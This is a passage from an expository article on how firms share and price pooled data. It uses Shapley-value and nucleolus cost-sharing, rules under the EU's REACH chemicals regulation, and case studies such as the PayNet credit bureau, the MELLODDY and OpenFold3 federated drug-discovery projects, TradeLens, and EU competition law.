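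With two owners, the core contains only a price of zero. Suppose two buyers are paying €30,000 each and each owner is getting €30,000. One owner could offer the study to both buyers for €20,000 each. The buyers would save money, and that owner would collect €40,000. Handing over a copy costs nothing, so the owners can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches zero. Béal and Deschamps compare this to Bertrand competition, and note that EU competition law would condemn owners who agreed on a price to avoid this competition.

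The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, selects a single division. It looks at how much each group saves compared with acting on its own, and makes the smallest saving as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. With a sole owner, it sets the same price as the Shapley value, €30,000 per buyer. At that price, the three buyers together save €30,000 by not repeating the study themselves, and the owner and any two buyers gain €30,000 from the remaining buyer. A higher price would reduce the three buyers' saving, and a lower price would reduce the gain to the owner and two buyers. With two owners, the nucleolus sets a price of zero, because it always lies in the core when the core isn't empty.

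| Firms that hold the study | Each buyer pays under the Shapley value | Each owner receives under the Shapley value | Each buyer pays under the nucleolus | Total that owners can collect in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €30,000 | €90,000 | €30,000 | €0 to €120,000 |
| 2 | €30,000 | €30,000 | €0 | €0 |
| 3 | €30,000 | €10,000 | €0 | €0 |

The two rules can differ only when at least one item has more than one owner. In one of Dehez and Tellone's examples, four items cost 6, 4, 10 and 12 to replace, and only the first has two owners.

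| Firm | Items it holds | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Pays 8 | Pays 6.5 |
| 2 | Item 1 | Pays 5 | Pays 6.5 |
| 3 | Items 1 and 2 | Pays 1 | Pays 2.5 |
| 4 | Items 3 and 4 | Receives 14 | Receives 15.5 |

Under the nucleolus, firm 2 pays as much as firm 1, which has no data, because firm 3 also holds firm 2's only item.

Dehez and Tellone prefer the Shapley value, even though it can fall outside the core, because they think the core is often unfair. They consider two firms whose datasets differ by a single item. Suppose the full set costs €120,000 to replace, one firm has all of it, another lacks only an item that costs €6,000, and two more have nothing. In the core, only the firm with the full set can receive anything, and at most €6,000, while the firm that lacks one item may even have to pay. Under the Shapley value, the two firms without data pay €30,000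 each, and the other two receive €33,000 and €27,000, a difference equal to the cost of the missing item.

### The principles behind each rule

Béal and Deschamps look for axioms that single out one rule, partly to help judges and arbitrators see what they would be endorsing. The Shapley value and the nucleolus both satisfy three of these axioms. Payments must add up to zero. Negotiating over the items one by one must give the same result as negotiating over them together. When every item has a single owner, each firm must give up the same amount from the best result it could hope for. For the €120,000 study, a sole owner would hope to receive the full cost and gets €30,000 less, while a buyer would hope to pay nothing and pays €30,000.

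The rules separate over what happens when several firms hold the same item:

- For the nucleolus, Béal and Deschamps add the axiom that deleting an item with more than one owner changes nobody's payment.
- For the Shapley value, they instead require that a buyer's price doesn't depend on how many firms own the item, and that firms with identical data get equal treatment.

They also describe all the rules under which firms negotiate item by item and the outcome is always in the core. These rules must satisfy the deletion axiom, and their payments must add up to zero. The rules don't have to require equal concessions, only that no firm pays more than the cost of the data it lacks or receives more than the cost of the data it holds.

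Under the two axioms about duplicates, an item with two owners must be free and the price can't depend on the number of owners, so an item with one owner must be free too. Béal and Deschamps show that, given the other basic axioms, the only rule that satisfies both duplicate axioms is that nobody pays for data.

The choice between the core and the Shapley value therefore depends on whether buyers should benefit when two firms happen to run the same study. If owners can set their own prices, they will undercut each other, so the core is the better prediction. But a firm that expects a rival to duplicate its study would then expect to recover none of the cost, so it has a reason to wait for someone else to run it. The Shapley value preserves some of the reward for running the study, but someone has to enforce the price.

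Under any of these rules, the firms must also agree on what the data would cost to replace. Dehez and Tellone expect this to be the hardest part, because a firm gains by exaggerating the cost of its own data. If a sole owner convinced the other three firms that its €120,000 study would cost €160,000 to repeat, it would receive €120,000 instead of €90,000.

### Sharing animal tests under REACH

Dehez and Tellone developed data games after hearing about a problem in the European chemical industry. REACH, the EU regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, took effect in June 2007. Any firm that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its hazards. A firm without the data can't sell the substance. The regulation covers about 30,000 chemicals, and many firms need the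 same tests.

Under Article 27, reproduced in ReachOnline's *Sharing of existing data in the case of registered substances*, a newcomer must ask earlier registrants for any tests on vertebrate animals that it needs, and may ask them for other data. Both sides must make every effort to agree and to share costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. According to ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022), firms may run new animal tests only as a last resort, and they can use study summaries submitted at least 12 years earlier for registration without paying.

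The system worked less well than legislators had hoped, especially for small firms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) therefore spelled out what an agreement must contain. The agreement must list each study and its cost, justify the administrative costs, and include a formula for sharing the costs. The formula must provide for refunds to existing members when new ones join. A firm pays only for information it needs for its own registration. If the firms can't agree on a formula, they pay equal shares.

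Equal shares give the same result as the Shapley value in simple cases. If one of four firms paid €120,000 for a study, the other three each owe it €30,000. If a fifth firm then joins the four co-owners, it pays an equal share of €24,000, and each of the others gets €6,000 back. The formula for data games also gives these amounts, with n = 5 and t = 4. In the core, however, the fifth firm would pay nothing, because the four owners would compete to supply it. The default rule under REACH therefore makes late arrivals pay even when many firms already hold the data.

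The legal price depends on costs, though, not on what the data is worth to the buyer. Under ECHA's guidance, data sharing should not generate a profit. Firms may use either the original cost of a study or the cost of repeating it, and the two can differ greatly for old studies. ECHA's *Typical cost elements in data sharing* adds that owners may not charge more just because a firm registers late, and must justify any adjustment for inflation or risk. For data from the 1980s or 1990s, a newcomer could argue that payments under earlier laws have already covered the cost.

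Firms can agree on formulas other than equal shares, and Béal and Deschamps had no data on which formulas firms used. The Shapley value therefore matches the legal default, but not necessarily common practice.

### How the law changes the disagreement point

Suppose a newcomer could earn €500,000 by selling a chemical, but its entry would reduce the existing seller's profit by €300,000. The existing seller owns an animal study that cost €120,000, which the newcomer needs but may not repeat. If the owner could refuse to share the study, then without a deal there would be no entry, which is the disagreement point. Entry would create a joint gain of €200,000, which the firms would split equally under the Nash bargaining solution. The newcomer would pay €400,000 for the study, more than three times what it cost, and each firm would be €100,000 better off.

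If talks fail, REACH lets the newcomer ask ECHA for permission to refer to the study in its own registration, provided it proves that it has paid the owner a share of the cost. The owner can claim a proportionate share. If it hands over the full report, it can claim an equal share instead and enforce that claim in a national court. With two firms, an equal share is €60,000.

The disagreement point is now that the newcomer enters and pays the owner about €60,000. The owner therefore has no reason to accept less, and the newcomer has no reason to pay more, except to avoid delay and legal fees. If entry would cost the owner €600,000 in lost sales, no voluntary deal would be possible without REACH, because the newcomer could never pay enough to cover the loss. Under REACH the newcomer can enter anyway, and the owner is compensated for the study but not for the lost sales.

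ECHA doesn't grant permission automatically. Andrew Fasey, then a member of ECHA's Board of Appeal, and Luca Bolzonello explain why in a personal article, *Decisions of the Echa Board of Appeal* (2020). Data owners could use the ban on repeat testing to keep rivals out or to charge inflated costs. But if permission were automatic, newcomers could refuse reasonable terms and leave owners to sue for payment. Fasey and Bolzonello knew of no such case, so they call this second problem hypothetical.

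At first, ECHA looked mainly at how the two sides had behaved in the talks. The Board of Appeal later preferred a test based on the terms themselves, because firms can predict its outcome more easily. Under that test, the newcomer gets permission if the owner's terms are unclear, unfair or discriminatory and the owner doesn't correct them when challenged. The Board has found that a risk premium and annual surcharges were not actual costs, and that exempting all the existing registrants' affiliates from payment was discriminatory. If the terms are lawful, ECHA may refuse permission, and the newcomer then has to accept them or stay out. Either way, the price is likely to be close to a share of the cost.

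How the firms negotiate still matters. In a dispute it decided in March 2021, ECHA (2021) described its task as assessing both parties' efforts to reach an agreement. ECHA's list for 2019 includes a claim it rejected that February, in a case partly about whether the firms' substances were the same. But four decisions it lists between February and September 2022 all favoured the firm seeking data, and the issues included unanswered messages and unclear cost formulas. Two of those cases closed without ECHA granting permission, because the firm didn't prove that it had paid or the dispute ended in some other way.

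The Commission has since abandoned the wider revision of REACH that it promised in 2020. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025. Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not propose the revision, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission will instead simplify the rules through committee procedures that don't reopen the main law, according to a June note from the Council of the European Union, *REACH Regulation* (2026). Article 27 therefore stays, although the Commission could still change details such as those in Regulation 2016/9.

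According to the same note, inspectors in 29 countries found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. A firm that can sell without registering has little reason to pay for anyone's study.

### Data is copied, not divided

The Shapley value divides a fixed total, which makes sense for money but not for something firms can copy. In an example from *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* (Chen, 2020), two firms' datasets are each worth 1 alone and 2 together, measured by the value of the model a firm could train on them. The Shapley value gives each firm 1, which is what it had before. But each firm can have its own copy of the joint model, which is worth 2.

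This objection applies when the model itself is the reward. It doesn't affect data games, where every firm gets all the data and only the payments need dividing. When the model is the reward, Chen would still use the Shapley value to measure contributions. No single member could receive more than the value of the joint model, but the rewards would no longer have to add up to that value.

The change also requires a new test of stability. Suppose three firms are each worth 1 alone, any two are worth 2, and all three are worth 3. If each receives a model worth 1.5, any pair receives 3 in total, more than the pair's value of 2, so the arrangement passes the usual test. Yet two firms could leave, train a model worth 2 and each keep a copy. Under Chen's test, an arrangement is stable only if every group has at least one member whose reward is already as good as the model the group could make on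 its own.

Checking every group would take a long time with many firms, but Chen shows that one check per firm is enough. When the firms are ranked by the value of their rewards, from lowest to highest, each firm's reward must be worth at least as much as a model trained on its own data and the data of every firm ranked below it. The result assumes that adding data never makes a model worse.

### Models of different quality

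If every firm receives the full model, those that contributed a lot may resent those that contributed little. A mediator can instead give out models of different quality, for example by training some on only part of the data. In Chen's preferred outcome, the largest contributor gets the full model and the others get models valued in proportion to their Shapley values.

That outcome isn't always stable. Suppose A's data is worth 9 alone, and B and C each hold half of another dataset. The two halves are worth 8 together, but either half without the other is worth nothing and adds nothing to A's data. All the data combined is worth 10. The Shapley value is 6.7 for A and 1.7 each for B and C, so proportional rewards give A a model worth 10 and the others models worth 2.5. B and C would do better to leave and pool their data, since each would then get a model worth 8. Chen suggests that a penalty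 for leaving could keep such a group together. In this example, the penalty would have to be at least 5.5.

Sim and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, adjust the rewards instead. A later paper, *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024), writes their rule as

reward_i = v(N) × (φ_i / largest φ)^ρ

where v(N) is the value of the full model. When ρ is 1, rewards are proportional to the Shapley value. As ρ falls towards zero, firms with small contributions get better models, while the largest contributor keeps the full one. In the example, lowering ρ to 0.16 raises B's and C's rewards to just over 8, and they no longer gain by leaving. Sim and colleagues don't use values above 1, which would make the weaker models worse without being needed for any other goal.

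The rule for dividing the gains depends on how the mediator measures contributions. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) argues that absolute improvements can be misleading. Raising a model's value from 1 to 2 doubles it, while raising it from 10 to 12 adds a fifth, yet the usual Shapley value gives more credit for the second increase. The paper measures proportional improvements instead, and its rule meets the same fairness and incentive conditions. Two models with the same measured value may also differ in how well they predict, so in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* the mediator chooses, among models of the right value, one closer to the full model.

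### When the members compete

These methods assume that a model is worth the same to a firm whatever models the other firms have, which isn't true of competitors.

Suppose a mediator rewards the taxi firms in this way, with ρ = 1, and measures a model's value by the amount of data used to train it. The Shapley values are then 100 for A, 80 for B and 60 for C. A gets a model trained on all 240 units, B on 192 and C on 144. The table shows the payoff indices without side payments.

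| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | −4.7 | −13.7 | −28.7 |
| Models in proportion to contributions | −1.9 | −5.7 | −11.9 |
| All three pool | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| A and B pool | 2.2 | 2.2 | −37.8 |

All three firms do better than with no sharing, including A, which would be slightly worse off under full pooling. The arrangement also passes Chen's test. If A and B left together, they would have only 180 units of data, and both would have worse models than before.

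A and B would still leave, because C would fall from 144 units to 60. Their own models would get worse, but their profits would rise. A test that compares only the quality of models can't detect this incentive to leave. Lowering ρ would make the problem worse by giving C a better model. Raising ρ wouldn't solve it, because no division of the data among these three firms is stable without payments.

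Chen's main example is a group of hospitals that pool brain scans to train a tumour detector. If the hospitals are in different cities, a better detector at one does not harm the others, and rewarding them with models can work as intended. If they compete for the same patients, the mediator also has to consider how each hospital's model affects the others. The contract that Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose does this by keeping market shares unchanged. This protects each firm from losing by the agreement, but two firms might still do better by leaving out a third.

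## What existing data pools show

Lenders were pooling customer records long before drug companies began training models together. A lender wants to know whether an applicant has repaid earlier loans, but only the applicant's previous lenders have those records, and they compete with the new lender for reliable customers. In many countries, lenders therefore send repayment records to a credit bureau, which supplies them to other lenders.

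Pagano and Jappelli (1993), in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, model when lenders will set up such a bureau. Each bank knows the people in its own area but can't tell good risks from bad among newcomers, whose old banks have that information. Banks therefore have more reason to share when customers move often, and less when they fear new competitors. Jappelli and Pagano (2000) explain in a survey that if rivals can enter freely, a bank that reports its customers' records helps those rivals compete for those customers.

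Evidence across countries is less clear. The credit-reporting research group PERC (2014) cites Bruhn, Farazi and Kanz, who found that voluntary sharing systems are less likely where banks compete less. The two findings may be compatible, because banks in a concentrated market have more profit to lose if sharing lets competitors in. But comparisons between countries don't show which banks held out.

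### How a credit bureau for small firms grew

*How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2021) follows individual lenders as they joined PayNet, a US credit bureau. PayNet opened in 2001 to cover loans and leases on business equipment, such as trucks, copiers and farm machinery.

To join PayNet, a lender had to hand over all its past records and keep supplying new ones. It could then pay to look up individual applicants and customers, but it couldn't download files in bulk. Lenders that hadn't joined had no access. PayNet collected the records directly from members' computer systems, audited them and expelled members that misreported. Its reports didn't name the lenders.

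PayNet therefore worked much like the taxi firms' open treaty, which any firm could sign. Unlike full pooling in the taxi example, it let members look up one another's records only one borrower at a time.

Because members had to supply their old records, the researchers could see how each lender had behaved before it joined. They drew 20,000 borrowers at random and traced more than 400,000 of their contracts between 1998 and 2014. The sample covers 218 lenders, including eight of the ten largest in the business. All 218 eventually joined, so researchers can use the data to explain why some joined sooner than others, but not why other lenders never joined.

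Liberti and colleagues divided the business into markets, each covering one type of equipment in one region of the country. They measured each market's switch rate, the share of borrowers who leave a lender from one quarter to the next, which was typically 3 per cent. They then estimated how a lender's situation affected how long it took to join, which averaged 5.2 years. The table converts their main estimates into percentages. Each row holds the other characteristics constant, and a standard deviation is a typical difference between lenders.

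| Characteristic of the lender | Time until it joined |
|---|---|
| Switch rate in its own markets higher by one standard deviation | 39% shorter |
| Switch rate in markets it might enter higher by one standard deviation | 35% longer |
| Total lending (in logarithms) higher by one standard deviation | 51% shorter |
| Share of its own markets higher by one standard deviation | 50% longer |
| Lends against three or fewer types of equipment | 140% longer |

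Lenders joined PayNet early if their customers already switched lenders often, because they had little to lose by sharing records. They also joined early if borrowers in the markets they might enter rarely switched. PayNet's records helped them tell good borrowers from bad in those markets, which is hard for an outsider. Both results fit Pagano and Jappelli's view that lenders weigh access to unknown customers against the risk of losing known ones.

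The study can't test the taxi model's prediction that firms share less when product similarity, γ, is high. The rate at which borrowers switch lenders mostly measures how well existing lenders are protected by what they alone know, rather than how similar their loans are. Borrowers may stay with a lender only because no other lender knows their history, even if the loans on offer are almost identical.

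### Large lenders went first

In the taxi model, any firms that stay out of an open treaty are the largest, but at PayNet the large lenders joined first. The 23 that joined in 2001 and 2002 typically had bigger loan books than the rest and covered more regions and types of equipment.

Liberti and colleagues attribute this to differences in how lenders make decisions. Large, diversified lenders rely on statistical models, which improve with more data. Small specialists rely on their own knowledge of a trade and its borrowers, and they lose some of that advantage when they share records. The taxi model does not include this difference.

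Among lenders with the same total lending, those with a larger share of their own markets joined later, which is closer to the model's prediction that the leading firm holds back. However, neither size nor market share had a statistically significant effect in a simpler test with one observation per lender, while the effects of switch rates and of specialising in a few types of equipment remained significant.

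PayNet's early members also had to join without knowing who would follow. Wells Fargo, one of the large early members, said that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". A lender that joined alone would have had to pay to connect its systems and would have got nothing back, whereas a firm that signs the open treaty alone in the taxi example loses nothing.

### Pressure on the lenders outside

The taxi model also predicts that a pool harms the firms outside it. To test this at PayNet, Liberti and colleagues looked at lenders that had not yet joined and compared customers of the same lender in the same quarter. Once another lender had shared a customer's file, that customer's chance of leaving in a given quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points, or almost a quarter of the usual rate. Part of the increase could have another cause, since these customers already had another lender to borrow from.

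Results for whole lenders are consistent with this. An outsider's market share fell by about 8.5 per cent when the number of members in its markets doubled. The paper reports a fall of an eighth for a doubling, but that is the effect of a 2.7-fold increase, because the estimate uses natural logarithms. More of the outsider's remaining customers also fell behind on payments, although the evidence for this is weaker.

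These losses gave outsiders a reason to join. A lender joined in about 63 per cent less time when the logarithm of the number of members in its markets was one standard deviation higher. This pattern matches the taxi example, in which A signs the open treaty once it expects B and C to share without A, though lenders in the same market might also have joined around the same time for another reason, such as a change in their industry.

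PayNet can't show whether lenders would have chosen to exclude a rival, as A and B exclude C. An independent company ran the bureau and charged for each file, so it had good reason to admit more lenders.

Liberti and colleagues found that lenders entered 20 per cent more new markets a year after joining than before, but they didn't observe members' profits. Their earlier paper, *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization* (2016), found that small lenders accounted for most of the expansion into new regions and industries. The firms with the least data may therefore have had the most to gain, as in the taxi model, even though they tended to join late.

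Borrowers with good records also gained. Their total credit rose by 8.6 per cent after a lender first shared their file, while credit to borrowers who had been more than 30 days late with a payment fell by 9.7 per cent. Switching increased as membership grew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lenders used the bureau to collude.

### Ten drug companies train a model together

Drug companies test large numbers of molecules and keep most of the results secret. From 2019 to 2022, ten of them used federated learning in the MELLODDY project to train models on their combined results. Each firm trained a copy of the model on its own computers and shared only the resulting changes to the model. All ten learned from a common description of molecules, but each built its own model for its private tests.

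*MELLODDY* (2022) reports that the project's combined data included more than 2.6 billion measurements from over 21 million molecules and 40,000 types of test. All ten firms' models improved, at least on average across their tests. The gains were markedly larger for predicting safety and how the body absorbs and processes a drug. Adding data kept improving the models, but by less and less, as the cost formula in the taxi model assumes.

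The improvements were modest. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that joint training closed 4 per cent of the gap between each firm's own model and a perfect one when the model sorted molecules into classes, and 2 per cent when it predicted a number. A firm with a classification score of 0.70 out of 1 would therefore have reached about 0.71.

Those scores cover only molecules similar to ones the firm had already tested. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) explains that the project needed another measure for less familiar molecules, where a partner's data might help more. This measure reflects how often a model can give a definite answer at a chosen error rate, and it rose by a median of 12 per cent.

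In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, recalls that the firms that put in a lot of data got little out, while those that put in little got more. The taxi model predicts this, since C's costs fall much further than A's when they pool. But Buchanan gives no figures, so it isn't clear how unequal the gains were.

The size of the group is harder to explain. In the taxi model, nine of ten equal firms would rather exclude the tenth unless γ is below about 0.025, but all ten drug companies trained together. They may have competed very little where the models were used, for instance because they worked on different diseases. The EU's Innovative Medicines Initiative also gave the project public money as a single consortium, so a smaller group couldn't simply leave with the same funding.

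The project can't show which explanation is right, because outsiders don't know how closely the firms' research programmes competed. Even the overlap between their molecules is secret. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* notes that the partners couldn't fully compare their molecules, because doing so would have revealed what each was working on.

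### Smaller groups train on protein structures

Later projects have been more selective about who takes part. One of them predicts how a potential drug fits against a protein. Apheris, a Berlin company, runs the network and supplies its software. The main public archive holds over 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have many more such structures in their own files.

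AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson committed their data in March 2025 to fine-tune OpenFold3, a public model from Columbia University, as Apheris announced in *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data* (2025). Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda did the same that October, according to *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025). The five firms then trained the model on 20,167 private structures.

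Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports large gains on 1,056 structures that the firms had kept out of training. The share of molecules the joint model placed correctly rose from 28.9 to 46.8 per cent, and the share of good predictions of where molecule and protein meet rose from 35.6 to 52.1 per cent. The joint model also did better than any model trained further on one firm's data alone. Since the test combined structures from all five firms, it doesn't show how much each firm gained.

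One possible reason for the larger gains is that each firm had only a few thousand structures, so its partners' data made a big difference. The prediction task was also far from solved, which is consistent with the taxi model, where firms are keener to pool data when the learning task is hard. The comparison with MELLODDY is imperfect, though, because the two projects used different kinds of data and different measures of success.

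The five firms' contributions were also fairly similar in size, which makes pooling easier in the two-firm model. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, all the firms trained in step, partly so that each would contribute equally. A firm that wasn't ready had to wait for the next round. Equal contributions would avoid the problem Buchanan described, but they may result as much from careful planning as from bargaining over size.

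The network has nine members, but only those that take part in a project receive its model. Apheris states that the trained model belongs to the participating firms, whereas Amsen's article describes a public tool that improves for everyone. *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, Human Progress' extract from a *Nature* report, mentions no plans to offer the firms' model beyond member companies. The network's rules therefore leave outsiders with weaker models, as PayNet's rules left outsiders without records.

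For the next project, which predicts how strongly molecules bind to proteins, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are working with AstraZeneca. Astex and Takeda are not among the founding partners. We would expect such changes of partner if the core were empty. But Apheris says firms choose projects to suit their scientific priorities, and nobody outside the network knows whether any firm asked to join and was refused.

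### One company in the middle

Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through its TuneLab platform, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. According to Amsen, more than 600 companies applied when the platform launched in 2025, and Lilly had admitted about 50 by April 2026. Lilly interviews applicants about how rigorous their science is and whether the platform suits their needs.

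A hub of this kind lets the central firm control who joins, which an open pool does not. In the taxi example, A does better at the centre of two links, with an index of −2.2, than in a full pool, with −5.0. The comparison with TuneLab is loose because its users train shared models and so benefit from one another's data through Lilly.

TuneLab is unusual because we know roughly how many firms applied and how many got in. But we don't know how much data the applicants that didn't get in held, or how closely they competed with Lilly. Lilly may have rejected some to avoid helping a rival or because their data was poor, and some may still be waiting for an answer.

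Other firms use a neutral go-between. In the FAITE project, five drug companies are testing joint training of predictive models for antibodies and other biological drugs. The law firm Faegre Drinker collected information about each company's data and needs and gave the group anonymous summaries, as it describes in *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026). The summaries ease Arrow's problem of valuing data without seeing it.

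Some drug companies have also decided to produce new data and publish it. Pfizer helps lead one such project, Ligand-AI, and AstraZeneca takes part. In the taxi model, a firm with a lot of data would have little reason to do this. If an outside project gave A, B and C 60 new units each, A's index would fall from −4.7 to −5.1, because its rivals would gain more.

In Amsen's article, Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca suggests this is because existing data lacks variety, since companies have mostly tested molecules relevant to known diseases. Data of a kind nobody has would help firms more equally, and in the taxi model everyone benefits when costs fall equally.

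### A shipping platform that closed

Pools can also fail after rivals have joined. In 2018 the shipping line Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a platform on which carriers, ports and customs offices shared documents and container locations. Competing carriers hesitated at first because one of their largest rivals was behind it. MSC and CMA CGM agreed to join in 2019, and Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express soon followed. Together these carriers handled more than half of the world's container cargo.

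In November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they would shut down TradeLens, saying that the industry as a whole had not taken part and that the platform had not become commercially viable. The Chinese carrier COSCO had meanwhile backed a separate network, GSBN, which Hapag-Lloyd also joined.

The models of stability don't describe this kind of failure well. Running a pool costs nothing in the taxi model, but TradeLens had to cover its costs. It was also most useful to a shipper when nearly every carrier and port on a route supplied data. Rivals' distrust of Maersk may have slowed its growth, although the announcement doesn't show how much that mattered compared with costs or weak demand.

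### What competition law allows

EU competition law restricts what rivals may share and whom they may leave out. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits outweigh the harm and customers get a fair share of those benefits. The European Commission explains how it applies this rule to cooperation between competitors in guidelines it revised in 2023.

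The guidelines are strictest about information that helps rivals predict one another's behaviour, especially their future prices or output. Other exchanges are riskier when the data is recent, detailed and commercially sensitive, and when only a few firms supply the market. The taxi firms could probably share old journey times with little difficulty, but sharing next month's fares would be treated much like an agreement to fix them.

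The guidelines recommend that each firm in a data pool see only its own data and an aggregate of the other firms' data. An independent manager can enforce this, and the pool should collect only what it needs for its purpose. Federated learning and intermediaries such as Faegre Drinker can help firms follow this advice, but a jointly trained model that set fares could still weaken competition.

The guidelines also warn that a pool can shut out competitors. The danger is greatest when the shared data is strategically important, the members cover much of the market and other firms can't get access. A and B's pool in the running example fits this description closely, because much of the pool's profit comes from excluding C.

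In *Asnef-Equifax*, a 2006 case about a Spanish credit register, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the register doesn't reveal which lender supplied a record, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. PayNet is American, so EU law didn't govern it, but it also hid lenders' names and required every member to share.

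A later case concerned access to a pool run by Insurance Ireland, a trade association whose members used its database of insurance claims to detect fraud. The Commission took the preliminary view that the association had delayed or denied access to some competitors, which put them at a disadvantage in the Irish motor insurance market. In 2022 the association promised to open the database to members and non-members on fair and equal terms. The case ended without a finding that the association had broken the law, but it is the clearest sign here that competitors may use control of a pool against outsiders, as the taxi model predicts.

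Competition law doesn't usually force firms to start a pool, whereas REACH requires the owners of animal test data to share it. But if the law let the taxi firms pool only on terms open to all three, they would in effect be choosing whether to sign the open treaty, and all three would sign it.
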